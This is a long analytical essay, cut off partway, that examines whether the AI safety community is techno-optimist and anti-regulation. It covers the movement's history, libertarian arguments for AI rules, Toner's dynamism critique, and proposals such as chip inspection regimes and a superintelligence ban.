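# Is the AI safety community pro-science and anti-regulation? The evidence on its views of technology, the state and AI

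## The claim and the groups it is about

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and writers trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Its members worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That loss would include a future where people survive but no longer have a say in what happens to them. The community's technical work centres on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In politics, its members focus on what rules should bind the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

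There are two conflicting descriptions of this network's politics. One is that safety advocates are the latest in a long line of opponents of technology, and that they ask for heavy regulation because such people always do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued this in *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, he says that Luddites oppose every new technology and that fear of AI is a moral panic, which sincere missionaries he calls "Baptists" spread and "Bootleggers" exploit. Brian Chau, in From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, grouped fear of AI with earlier panics over factory machines, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and blamed the same instinct for damage to clean energy, medicine, housing and transport. Critics who are not enemies of the community use a similar label. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The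 AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, calls its members "techno-skeptics" and compares them with people who worried about the printing press, radio and television, though he grants that some such sceptics turned out to be right.

The other description is that safety advocates are techno-optimists who dislike regulation but make an exception for AI. It comes mostly from people in or close to the network. In a comment on Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS called the San Francisco Bay Area's part of the movement a hive of techno-optimistic libertarians with a low opinion of what governments can do. Michel Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, writes that the typical safety advocate is "generally-pro-tech" and enjoys riding in Waymo's driverless taxis. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, in *AI Regulation’s Champions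 Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), observe that many so-called doomers are closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks than to the left.

Most of these witnesses have a stake. Andreessen invests in technology companies. Justen works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, and discloses this. JWS's remark is harder to dismiss as flattery because it was a complaint about the libertarians, but JWS also admitted that it was an overly broad stereotype. Some newer attacks fit neither description. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports accusations that safety advocates serve left-wing or globalist agendas, or want to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Scott Alexander, 2026) responds to the last accusation by pointing out that the company leaders now giving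 warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.

### Four claims in one

The techno-optimist description bundles together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Safety advocates support science and technology in general.
2. They distrust regulation in general.
3. They support binding rules on frontier AI.
4. Their exception for AI follows from a principle, one they would apply to any other technology that met the same conditions.

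The standard for judging the claim about technology is techno-optimism, the view that technology has on balance greatly improved human life and will go on doing so. A techno-optimist can still worry about particular inventions. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, treats technology's growing power to do both good and harm as the central problem of the century, and asks how to get the benefits while supplying enough safety. But worry can also extend to new technology in general. A speaker in Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* says, while admitting to massive oversimplification, that effective altruists (a main source of the safety community's money and staff) always look at what could go wrong with a new technology, while the progress movement is excited about what could go right.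 If that is accurate, the safety community is less enthusiastic about technology than its supporters suggest, for reasons that aren't specific to AI.

The progress movement in that comparison, usually called progress studies, investigates the causes of scientific and economic progress and tries to speed it up. Many of its concerns stem from the stagnation thesis, the claim that progress in rich countries has slowed since about 1970, partly because of regulation. Anyone who accepts that thesis has a reason to distrust regulators that is unrelated to AI, and asking them to supervise the most important new technology of the period goes against that distrust. A believer in stagnation would recognise Chau's list of damaged industries, and if the techno-optimist description is right, many of the people Chau attacks would agree with most of it.

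People can like technology without disliking regulation. Matthew Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, notes that an unregulated electricity market would cause unacceptable pollution and death, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Someone who likes electricity and supports regulating it can take the same view of AI without making an exception. Neither of the two popular descriptions fits such people, though there may be many of them.

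People who distrust regulators can still disagree about whether to regulate AI. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that people may misuse AI and that AI systems may act against human interests, but concludes that governments are poorly suited to managing either danger because they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, has a similarly low opinion of regulators but reaches the opposite conclusion. Grace argues that regulators have to understand a particular thing to speed it up, but can slow down a broad field without understanding it, and that they do so every day, usually without meaning to. The two disagree about what the rules are for. Clumsy regulation is still useful if delay itself makes people safer, but it is a reason to keep the state away if safety depends on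 getting the details right.

Grace also offers a first attempt at the principle behind the exception. Grace argues that a good vision of a technological future includes the good technologies and leaves out the bad ones, and that a machine that will probably destroy the world is as bad as a technology can be, so refusing it is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is a weak principle, because an opponent of nuclear power or modified crops could say the same about those. The exception needs to rest on a feature that AI has and most technologies lack, for instance that the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo. The same feature should also rule out research that makes pathogens more dangerous, but not apartment buildings. One can check whether safety advocates sort technologies this way.

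### A grid of attitudes

Setting attitudes to technology in general against attitudes to limits on frontier AI gives four positions, three of which have an obvious occupant.

| | Favours limits on frontier AI | Opposes most limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to technology in general | The rationalist community around LessWrong (by its own account) | Effective accelerationists (e/acc) |
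| Hostile to much modern technology | "Bluesky AI" | No organised group |

The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an internet forum about clear thinking where people worked out many of the early arguments about AI risk. Its place in the grid is provisional because that placement is in dispute.

An accelerationist is someone who wants AI developed faster, or who opposes most rules that would slow it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that began promoting this view as a moral cause in late 2022. Justen says that fewer people use the name now than at its peak in 2024, and that the movement's outlook continues in what he calls the Tech Right, the group around Andreessen and the White House adviser David Sacks.

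"Bluesky AI", named after the social network, is also Justen's term for a left-leaning coalition that grew out of research on bias in AI systems and now also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Justen finds more open anti-technology feeling there than among people who think AI may end the world. But Justen writes from a neighbouring and sometimes rival camp, and the judgment fits the mood of the social network better than it fits the researchers. Two of the best-known researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, worked on "model cards", a now common way of documenting AI systems, which suggests they don't want to get rid of the technology.

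The cell is empty because people who dislike modern technology have little reason to defend the freedom to build its most powerful form.

Both descriptions of the safety community put it in the left-hand column and differ only about the row. A letter asking for a pause in AI development, or testimony for an AI bill, is therefore consistent with both, however strongly worded it is. Deciding between them requires evidence of what safety advocates say, fund and vote for on other subjects, such as vaccines, nuclear reactors, housing and gene editing.

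### From hastening AI to stopping it

The movement's origins are about as far from Luddism as one could get. In the mid-1990s a mailing list called the Extropians gathered transhumanists, people who want to use technology to lift the biological limits on human life. Its members included Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky. They hoped to hurry along the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds would begin to remake the world. In 1998, as Justen recounts, Yudkowsky wrote that getting there quickly was "the Interim Meaning of Life", because people were suffering, the planet was probably doomed and the Singularity would fix it. (Critics such as Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, trace the AI industry's present ambitions to a single set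 of once-fringe beliefs.)

In 2000 Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to put this into practice. According to the history page of the organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. MIRI gives no other reason for the reversal and does not mention disappointment with technology in general. For years afterwards it ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. An organisation's official history will naturally make its changes of mind look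 principled, but the 1998 essay and the conference programme are stronger evidence that Yudkowsky and the institute favoured new technology.

People who worried about AI and people who were building it stayed closely connected. At a party after the 2010 Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who within weeks gave DeepMind its first major investment. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning led to the creation of LessWrong.

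A second group came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began among philosophers in Oxford and at first directed money to people in extreme poverty. Its leaders were slow to accept the case about AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a harsh critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk an official area of grantmaking in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it, by Justen's count.

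For most of these years the community responded to the danger with research. MIRI worked on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018, and by 2020 its leaders doubted that this or anything else in the field would succeed in time. Even then, few people proposed asking anyone to stop developing AI. In December 2022, Grace described something close to a taboo. Colleagues who would happily spend fifteen years trying to design a benevolent superintelligence dismissed coordinating to slow AI down as hopelessly ambitious. Grace notes that this was one person's view of a large community.

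People who were there give several explanations for why the state figured so little in these plans, and their reasons matter for the claim about regulation. JWS blames ideology. Barnett, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, points to the scenarios people had in mind. In a 2011 debate Yudkowsky pictured a small team working on "a brain in a box in a basement", whose program would improve itself to overwhelming power within weeks or hours, too fast for any legislature to respond. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recalls a fear that governments, once convinced of AI's importance, would turn it into a weapons programme. Grace reports that people worried about handing the lead to less careful countries and antagonising friends who worked in AI, that admirers of technology were uncomfortable appearing to side with Luddism, and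 that some believed regulators would not know what they were doing.

Only the first and last of these explanations involve distrust of regulation. The others would have kept a social democrat away from government too, so the long neglect of policy is weaker evidence of libertarian views than it looks. The neglect was also not total. A contributor to a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, cites Jason Matheny, who co-chaired the task force behind a US national AI plan in 2016 and founded a policy research centre at Georgetown University in 2018.

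The shift towards public and policy work came around 2022. Another contributor to that discussion, from the Center for AI Safety, describes giving up much technical work that year to write for the public and policymakers, expecting interest to surge soon. ChatGPT was released that November. MIRI shifted much of its effort to public communication in 2023, started a technical governance programme in 2024 and drafted an international agreement against premature superintelligence in 2025. It now wants all AI development stopped until someone has solved alignment. This demand is drastic, but unlike a general objection to technology, it includes a condition for lifting it.

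### Who counts as the community

Frazier thinks the AI safety community is impossible to define precisely, and compares it to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last. The community has no formal membership, only shared worries. Yglesias adds that few of the people raising those worries say humanity is doomed. Recent guides to the debate no longer divide it into just two sides. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes a cautious middle between two opposing camps, and McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a range of competing ideologies.

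The answer depends on where the community's boundary is drawn. If it includes only LessWrong and MIRI, the community looks like the most extreme form of the techno-optimist description, with transhumanist origins, a libertarian streak, and a demand about AI more sweeping than almost anyone else's. If it also includes the policy organisations, the demand is more moderate. In an essay in Palladium, Landau-Taylor groups several of these organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists". A commenter on the LessWrong thread about the essay objected that such groups mostly seek transparency, safety research and groundwork for international agreements, and that few of them are working towards a pause.

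AI company staff are harder to classify. Frazier counts some of them as members of the community. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly over safety, and the company has many ties to effective altruism. Justen reports that some safety advocates regard it as the cautious developer the world needs and others as a hypocrite. Calling the community anti-technology is at least coherent if Anthropic is excluded, but very strange if the community includes one of the leading builders of the technology it wants restrained.

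The broadest definition of the community includes everyone who now campaigns on AI's dangers, and this group has been expanding. Since 2023, campaigners' concerns have come to include job losses and concentrated corporate power as well as extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes an organiser at Humans First, an advocacy group with a "Left Coalition" section, who treats present economic grievances as a way to interest people in the larger risks. People who join because of those grievances have no particular reason to favour nuclear power or object to zoning boards. The more of them one counts, the less the community as a whole will look like techno-optimists who make an exception for AI, even if the views of people on LessWrong haven't changed.

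Critics also choose which groups they mean. The letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction and aims its accusation at organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. This target is narrower than Andreessen's, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

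## What safety advocates have written about technology and the state

Safety advocates have spent years answering the charge that they dislike technology, and about as long arguing with one another over whether to involve governments. Most of this happened in blog posts and forum threads, where people explain their views at length to critical readers. These texts can show whether a position is consistent and whether the people who hold it reason about AI as they do about everything else, but not how many people hold it.

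### One dial or several

In June 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to explain why two people he admired, Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, had made arguments about AI that he found "bizarrely poor". Andreessen had just published his attack on AI fears, and Cowen had responded to a public statement about extinction risk. Mowshowitz suggested that neither was really trying to assess AI. He thought they believed that public debate is too crude to adjust policies one at a time, and that in practice a society has a single "Dial of Progress", running from restriction to freedom, which controls housing, energy and AI together.

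On this view, the ideal policy might well be freedom almost everywhere with a narrow exception for a technology that could kill everyone, but politics can't deliver such an exception. It will produce rules that favour established companies and hamper everyday uses of AI without reducing the real danger, and the same caution will spread to building houses and power plants. Anyone who talks about extinction is therefore holding back progress in general, whatever they intend, and the right response is to promote progress with whatever arguments are available.

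This is one side's theory about the other side's motives, so it deserves some suspicion. Mowshowitz cites a 2020 exchange in which Cowen reasoned this way about Covid, but nothing comparable from Andreessen. One commenter asked how the theory could fit Andreessen, since he was a "NIMBY", someone who opposes building near his own home.

Mowshowitz half believes in the dial, but he would rather have several, so that people could build more houses and solar panels while restraining chemical weapons and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. He takes Covid as evidence that this is possible. Most people in that debate wanted either more restrictions or fewer, but a few kept asking what each measure did, and over time the advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings became somewhat saner. Politicians have a reason to choose the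 sensible version of a policy only if somebody will support it and oppose the stupid one.

Mowshowitz writes that if there were only one dial for all technology, including AI, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go", even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects that people in a prosperous society, with something to look forward to, would make better decisions about AI. This is better evidence of his attitude to technology than a list of inventions he likes, because he would accept a risk he takes very seriously to get the other technologies.

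### How a libertarian comes to ask for a law

If AI can be slowed separately from other technologies, someone has to slow it, and the state is the obvious candidate. In 2023, a libertarian LessWrong contributor explained why they also support AI regulation. Some libertarians oppose government interference because it violates people's rights. Others oppose it because rules make running a business or doing research more expensive, which slows innovation and growth. The contributor argued that this second objection holds for most technologies but fails for one that will kill everyone by default, because delaying that technology is beneficial.

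In this argument, officials only have to be slow and obstructive in the ways libertarians have always complained about, which gives researchers time to solve the technical problem. Its author doesn't expect officials to catch a dangerous system by testing it or to settle any deep question of ethics. Grace had already argued that regulators can slow a field they don't understand, and this argument adds an explanation of why someone can believe that without giving up any libertarian premise. The objection that governments botch whatever they touch refutes it only if they would botch AI by speeding it up or putting it in worse hands.

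A libertarian who is frightened of AI might still oppose regulating it. Drake Thomas, who commented on a draft, supplied an example with invented numbers. Without government intervention, advanced AI arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance of destroying everything and a 10% chance of a utopia run by technology executives. With intervention, it arrives in twenty years, and the chance that someone has learned to control it rises to 20%. But even if someone has, there is a 75% chance that the result is an authoritarian dystopia, which leaves a 20% × 25%, or 5%, chance of a good outcome. Intervention doubles the chance of solving the technical problem but halves the chance of a good outcome, so a libertarian with these beliefs should oppose it.

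Advocates also disagree about how useful the extra time would be. One commenter would rather have 30 years and ten million researchers than 3,000 years and ten researchers, and doubts that halting chip production for a year in 2003 would have taught anyone much about alignment. The same commenter dislikes the idea of pausing large-model training in particular, because it would stop safety researchers from testing their ideas on more capable systems. Another LessWrong contributor predicts in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* that heavy regulation would make extinction more likely, and adds that advocates who never look for the downsides of their own proposals are close to writing propaganda.

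The libertarian post observed that libertarians who want AI rules tend to be gloomier than their allies. A reader pointed out that this could be a selection effect, because people who hate regulation have to be more frightened than others before they ask for it. For the same reason, libertarians who were only moderately worried about AI had no reason to join the campaign, so those who did join are weak evidence of where libertarian views usually lead.

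In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI addresses libertarians who object to state coercion on principle. He starts from the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. He argues that objecting when a company risks your life without asking is as consistent with libertarianism as objecting to being punched. Soares concludes that AI developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", at premiums that would make reckless behaviour unaffordable, though he doesn't expect any government to require it. The argument works if the risk is real, but one commenter replied that a libertarian can accept all of it and still not trust a democratic government to decide how large the risk is.

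In 2022 Scott Alexander asked why safety advocates were not fighting AI companies. He observed that they kept founding and investing in these companies, and compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He saw practical reasons not to fight the companies. Shaming would work best on the developers who cared most about safety, so those who cared less would take the lead. Safety researchers would lose access to the newest models, and AI researchers, who mostly like AI research, might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He also pointed out that American rules would not bind China.

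Alexander did consider regulation, including a cosy arrangement in which only three large companies could do advanced research, and only slowly. "As a sort-of-libertarian, I hate this," he wrote, but as a sort-of-utilitarian he would swallow his pride. His examples of regulation that works were Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and America's restrictions on nuclear power, which he said had effectively stopped those industries. He listed them, without satisfaction, among the prominent examples of governments stopping things, in a passage that also mentions regulatory failure.

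### Is AI an exception to anything?

Both the libertarians and Mowshowitz assume that technology is usually good and that AI needs a special case. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), Elmore borrows an idea from the rationalist Anna Salamon, who described a small girl bursting into tears at a spelling mistake because she thinks it means she can't be a writer. The girl has put two separate things in one mental bucket. Elmore argues that people do the same with technology, which includes ploughs, butterfly hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors for diabetics. In Elmore's view, these have so little in common that the overall record of technology is a poor guide to any new one.

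Elmore notes that people who say technology has always turned out well leave out nuclear bombs and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without holding the world back, by classifying them as "weapons". One could just as well classify AI as a "weapon" or an "alien mind", and either label would suggest a different forecast.

Matthew Barnett agreed with most of this in the comments but defended "technology is good" as a rule of thumb. He compared it to the rule that lying is bad, which he follows even though he knows some lies are justified, because it reminds him to demand strong evidence before telling one. Barnett thinks most people are too gloomy about new inventions. He had seen no convincing argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe, so he did not think anyone had met the burden of proof for treating AI as an exception.

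The two sides turned out to mean different things by an exception. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, imagined a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a wonderful future. In that case, he argued, AI would probably turn out to be good, like most technology, but the risk would still be far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course. Barnett replied that he too thought the risk was much too high and wanted careful regulation. But he denied that AI was likely to be *bad*, since in the most probable scenario it might be the best technology ever.

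Someone can want strict rules on AI without thinking it is an exception to technological progress, if they care about the worst outcomes as well as the most likely one. This version of the techno-optimist position is easier to defend than the usual one, but less distinctive, because most people already think about aircraft safety this way. MIRI's demand for a halt to the development of superintelligence rests on a stronger claim, that a catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it.

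### Control as the real complaint

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at a Georgetown research centre on security and technology, thinks critics are attacking the wrong thing when they call safety advocates anti-technology. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she writes that the label is "totally out of step" with the advocates she knows, who are nerdy early adopters and admirers of the industrial revolution. They aren't afraid of all risk either, since many come from effective altruism, where people like to calculate expected value and back long shots with enormous payoffs.

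Toner nevertheless thinks the critics have noticed something real, and she describes it using a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated and engineered world where people value stability and control. The distinction cuts across left and right. In the trade debates of the 1990s, dynamist free-traders faced a coalition of conservatives worried about sovereignty and progressives worried about social justice. The distinction is also separate from enthusiasm for technology, since a person can love new inventions and still want a central authority to decide which ones people may build.

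Toner doesn't consider AI safety inherently stasist, but she thinks several of its favourite policies are. Her main example is Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn, and asks what would happen if one were a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He concludes that a general ability to survive such draws would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invents the technology. Toner accepts that a philosopher might mean this as a thought experiment, but she hears the underlying assumption, that only control from the top can handle a sufficiently dangerous technology, in many parts of the community. *Open agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states it outright. The post sets out to address worries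 about concentrated power, then cites Bostrom's hypothesis as the reason why surveillance of computing power has to stay.

She has other examples:

- Safety advocates long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and perhaps that one would be best, because a small number could coordinate more easily.
- Some wanted to prevent misuse by keeping powerful models out of most people's hands, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation.
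- For some months in 2023, people working on existential risk treated a licence for training frontier models as their standard recommendation. Toner helped to run two workshops on the idea that August, which concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at that time.
- Advocates like to ask each other for a "theory of victory", which in practice usually means a story where one project builds advanced AI and wins.

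The part about licensing matters most for the claim that safety advocates distrust regulation, because people with a settled distrust of regulators are unlikely to have made a licensing regime their default proposal, even briefly. Toner was there and is criticising her own side, so she is a better witness on this than on how much her friends like technology.

Toner expects safety advocates to reply that dynamism is useless if everyone is dead. She agrees, and adds that a dynamic society requires human agency, so an economy of AI systems in which humans were powerless wouldn't count. Neither would a world that avoided this by giving enormous power to a few people. Her answer on black balls is less convincing. She says that if they exist, humanity is probably finished anyway, and that most dangerous technologies are likely to be shades of grey, where the risk depends on how society handles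 them. The first half of this answer offers no alternative to control for readers who believe that superintelligence is a black ball.

Toner admits that she doesn't really have solutions, but she judges proposals by Postrel's criteria for good rules. Postrel says such rules should let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, and make lasting commitments enforceable. They should also protect criticism and competition, and let people set up competing rules of their own within them. Transparency requirements fit these criteria well because they give outsiders information to act on, and whistleblower protections also fit well. Toner also favours independent auditors and openly available models, though with some "precautionary friction" before a company releases a frontier model openly. She likes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, the view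 that technologies which protect people and spread power should come first, though she couldn't match it to any of Postrel's rules.

In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Toner proposed an alternative to non-proliferation. There is usually a gap between when people foresee a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a bioweapon, and when models with that ability are widespread. She calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to build defences. She thinks trying to stop the spread altogether would fail without authoritarian oversight.

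### Building and transforming

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum soon replied to Toner. He agreed with much of her essay and thought it was usually right to move toward the libertarian ideal, but he objected that dynamism needs a predictable world. People cooperate in repeated games when the rules stay the same long enough for them to learn what works. If the payoffs keep changing, players can't tell whether they are still in the same game. Postrel's enforceable commitments and competing sets of rules take time to develop, so a technology that transforms everything at once could destroy the conditions that make dynamism work.

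He therefore wants to distinguish building things from transforming the world. More housing, more energy and better logistics change life in mostly foreseeable ways, and he thinks the obstacles to them are bad. AI and bioengineering might change everything at once. He thinks the best amount of disruption from these may be none, and that society should actively choose whether to build smarter-than-human AI instead of leaving the decision to the people who like risk the most.

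He proposes replacing Bostrom's urn with a landscape of possible technologies that many actors wander through at once. Most steps change little. Some open up several very different paths, as machine vision did when it made mass surveillance possible but not inevitable. A few lead to places nobody can leave, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The landscape improves on the urn because it leaves room for Toner's shades of grey and counts a dictatorship built to prevent extinction as one of the traps.

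His argument needs a clear line between building and transforming, but that line is hard to draw. His favourite example is the car, which looked like a better way of getting around but, he says, helped cause the sexual revolution by letting young people escape their neighbours. He accepts that there is a gradient, from zips to canned food to cars, so someone has to decide where on it collective choice begins. Toner's critics would want to know who decides, and he offers cultural norms instead. He does explain well how a person can want planning offices to stop obstructing housing and also want society to stop and think before building a superintelligence.

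Others have denied that limiting AI requires much control. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Plan A would make chip factories, large buyers and data centres register with governments and accept inspections, and would eventually let either country halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this with American rules on Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug. He says those rules greatly annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply costs $14 and the rules have not made the country a dictatorship. He guesses that the plan would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to the 95th.

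Alexander acknowledges some drawbacks. After 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He calls this a genuine loss of freedom, and worries that a less idealistic government would keep the ban and drop the parts of the plan that spread power around. His comparison rebuts the charge that the plan would create a surveillance state, since inspectors would visit factories and not homes. It is a weaker answer to Toner's charge. Even if the system is no more sinister than a pharmacy, it is stasist in Postrel's sense, because companies would need permission to resell a chip and two governments could switch off the rest.

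Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a stricter measure, a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He denies that this requires a global tyranny. Countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone on Earth obey an atomic energy agency every day, he argues, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them. He thinks a ban on secret billion-dollar data centres would impose even less on most people. He wants the force behind the ban to be lawful, predictable and easy to avoid, though as a last resort it includes airstrikes on data centres that defy the ban.

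The nuclear precedent shows that strict control of one technology can coexist with ordinary freedom. But the control only partly worked, as Yudkowsky concedes when he says proliferation was "greatly slowed". Several countries got the bomb, and the world survived. If one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a ban that was only as effective as nuclear control would fail.

### Does the exception follow from a principle?

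Grace's toothpaste comparison did not explain what justifies an exception for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is the scope of the gamble, in an answer headed *Are you anti-technology?* on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between risking your own life, your customers' lives, bystanders' lives and the whole species. They add that the gamble is worse because the field is immature and the odds are awful.

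Yudkowsky adds another feature, the lack of a second chance, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It opens with Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s, where no crew could repair it. Engineers usually learn from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next aircraft is safer. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to build a safer one.

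One can check these features against what the same circle of writers says about other technologies.

| Technology | Who bears the worst failure | Could people learn from it? | What these writers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test treatments | Volunteers | Yes | More of them (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| Nuclear power | Mostly people in one region | Yes | More of it (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
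| Coal in industrialising London | Bystanders | Yes | Worth it on balance (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| Gain-of-function research | Possibly everyone | Probably, at terrible cost | Restraint (Mowshowitz) |
| Superintelligent AI | Everyone | No | A ban until it is safe (Yudkowsky and Soares) |

The pattern mostly holds. Coal is the most telling example, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the smoke gave lung cancer to people who never agreed to it, and they still think coal left the world better off. So their principle can't be that nobody may impose risks on others, and their view of coal is in tension with Soares's use of the saying that your right to swing your fist ends at another person's nose. They object to a risk that would leave nobody to benefit.

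Gain-of-function research is a good test of whether safety advocates treat AI as a special case. An escaped pathogen can reach every country and nobody can recall it, so the argument from scope applies. The argument about learning from failure applies less, because humanity has lived through pandemics and some people would almost certainly survive to write new rules. A consistent advocate should therefore want tight limits on this research and tighter ones on superintelligence. Mowshowitz takes roughly this position, though he also lists chemical weapons, which can't end civilisation but belong on his list because people make them to kill.

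Human intelligence augmentation is a more awkward case. Yudkowsky and Soares champion it, and Yudkowsky has proposed a crash programme to make people clever enough to solve alignment. Smarter humans might also gain power over everyone else, and that could be hard to undo. Presumably the answer is that people grow up slowly and share human values, but then much depends on a judgement about AI in particular, because the general features don't settle the question.

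The features also describe what happens if AI goes wrong, not how likely that is, so Barnett could accept every one of them and still expect things to go well. Without some threshold of probability, the principle covers everything, since someone can always imagine a disaster that ends civilisation. Bostrom's urn is an example of the exception applied this broadly, because any future invention might be the black ball and the state must therefore watch all of them. Most of these writers stop well short of that. They like bold bets and refuse only those that could make further bets impossible. The Kelly criterion, a formula that gamblers use to decide how much to stake, follows the same logic.

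People would also give up less by making the exception if they could have most of AI's benefits without the dangerous kind. Grace thinks they could, because AI systems built for particular tasks are arguably more useful for many of the things people want, such as longer lives. This is one reason why the comparison with engineering fits some safety advocates better than others. In *Transhumanism and AI*, a LessWrong contributor writes that nobody calls a civil engineer "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stay up. That is a fair description of someone who tests models at an AI company. Yudkowsky is more like an engineer who wants no bridge at this crossing until somebody invents better steel, but is happy for people to build smaller ones elsewhere.

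### Who writes, and what it costs them

These writers all like to argue in public, and they may not resemble safety advocates who don't. The libertarian on LessWrong guessed that non-libertarians were the largest group among those who want AI rules because of extinction risk, and said that most of the policy and communications staff the author knew were liberal, apolitical or hard to label. If so, the most elaborate defences of AI rules come from a minority who had to explain why they support these rules despite generally opposing regulation. A liberal who has always thought that dangerous products need regulating has no such conflict to explain, and so no reason to write an essay about it.

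What newcomers read may be changing too. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded Toner's essay as one of its readings, under the title *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*. Its inclusion shows that teachers think the essay is worth discussing, which is some evidence that her criticism has reached the mainstream of the movement, though not that students agree with it. Outside the movement, the writers represent hardly anyone. After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026, Transformer contrasted the safety insiders who condemned the attack with members of the wider anti-AI public who celebrated it.

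Professing optimism is also easy. Any advocate whom critics call a Luddite has an obvious reason to mention nuclear power, and doing so commits them to nothing. A few of these statements were harder to make. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of their views on subjects such as cryonics and London's coal will be unpopular with the readers they want to persuade, and Toner criticised policies that her own colleagues had promoted. Mowshowitz offered his opponents a trade in which safety advocates would push harder for housing, energy, immigration and medical research, while believers in the single dial would shift their own efforts to those causes and stop dismissing extinction in public. Safety advocates would have to spend time and money to keep their side of the bargain, which would leave a better record of their commitment than essays do.

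## What accelerationists have written, and what they share with safety advocates

Mowshowitz correctly assumed in his offer that his opponents wanted more housing, energy and medical research as much as he did. Accelerationists and many safety advocates complain about the same reactor regulators and planning rules. But accelerationists also ask the state to do more than their slogans suggest, and they disagree about who should benefit from the acceleration.

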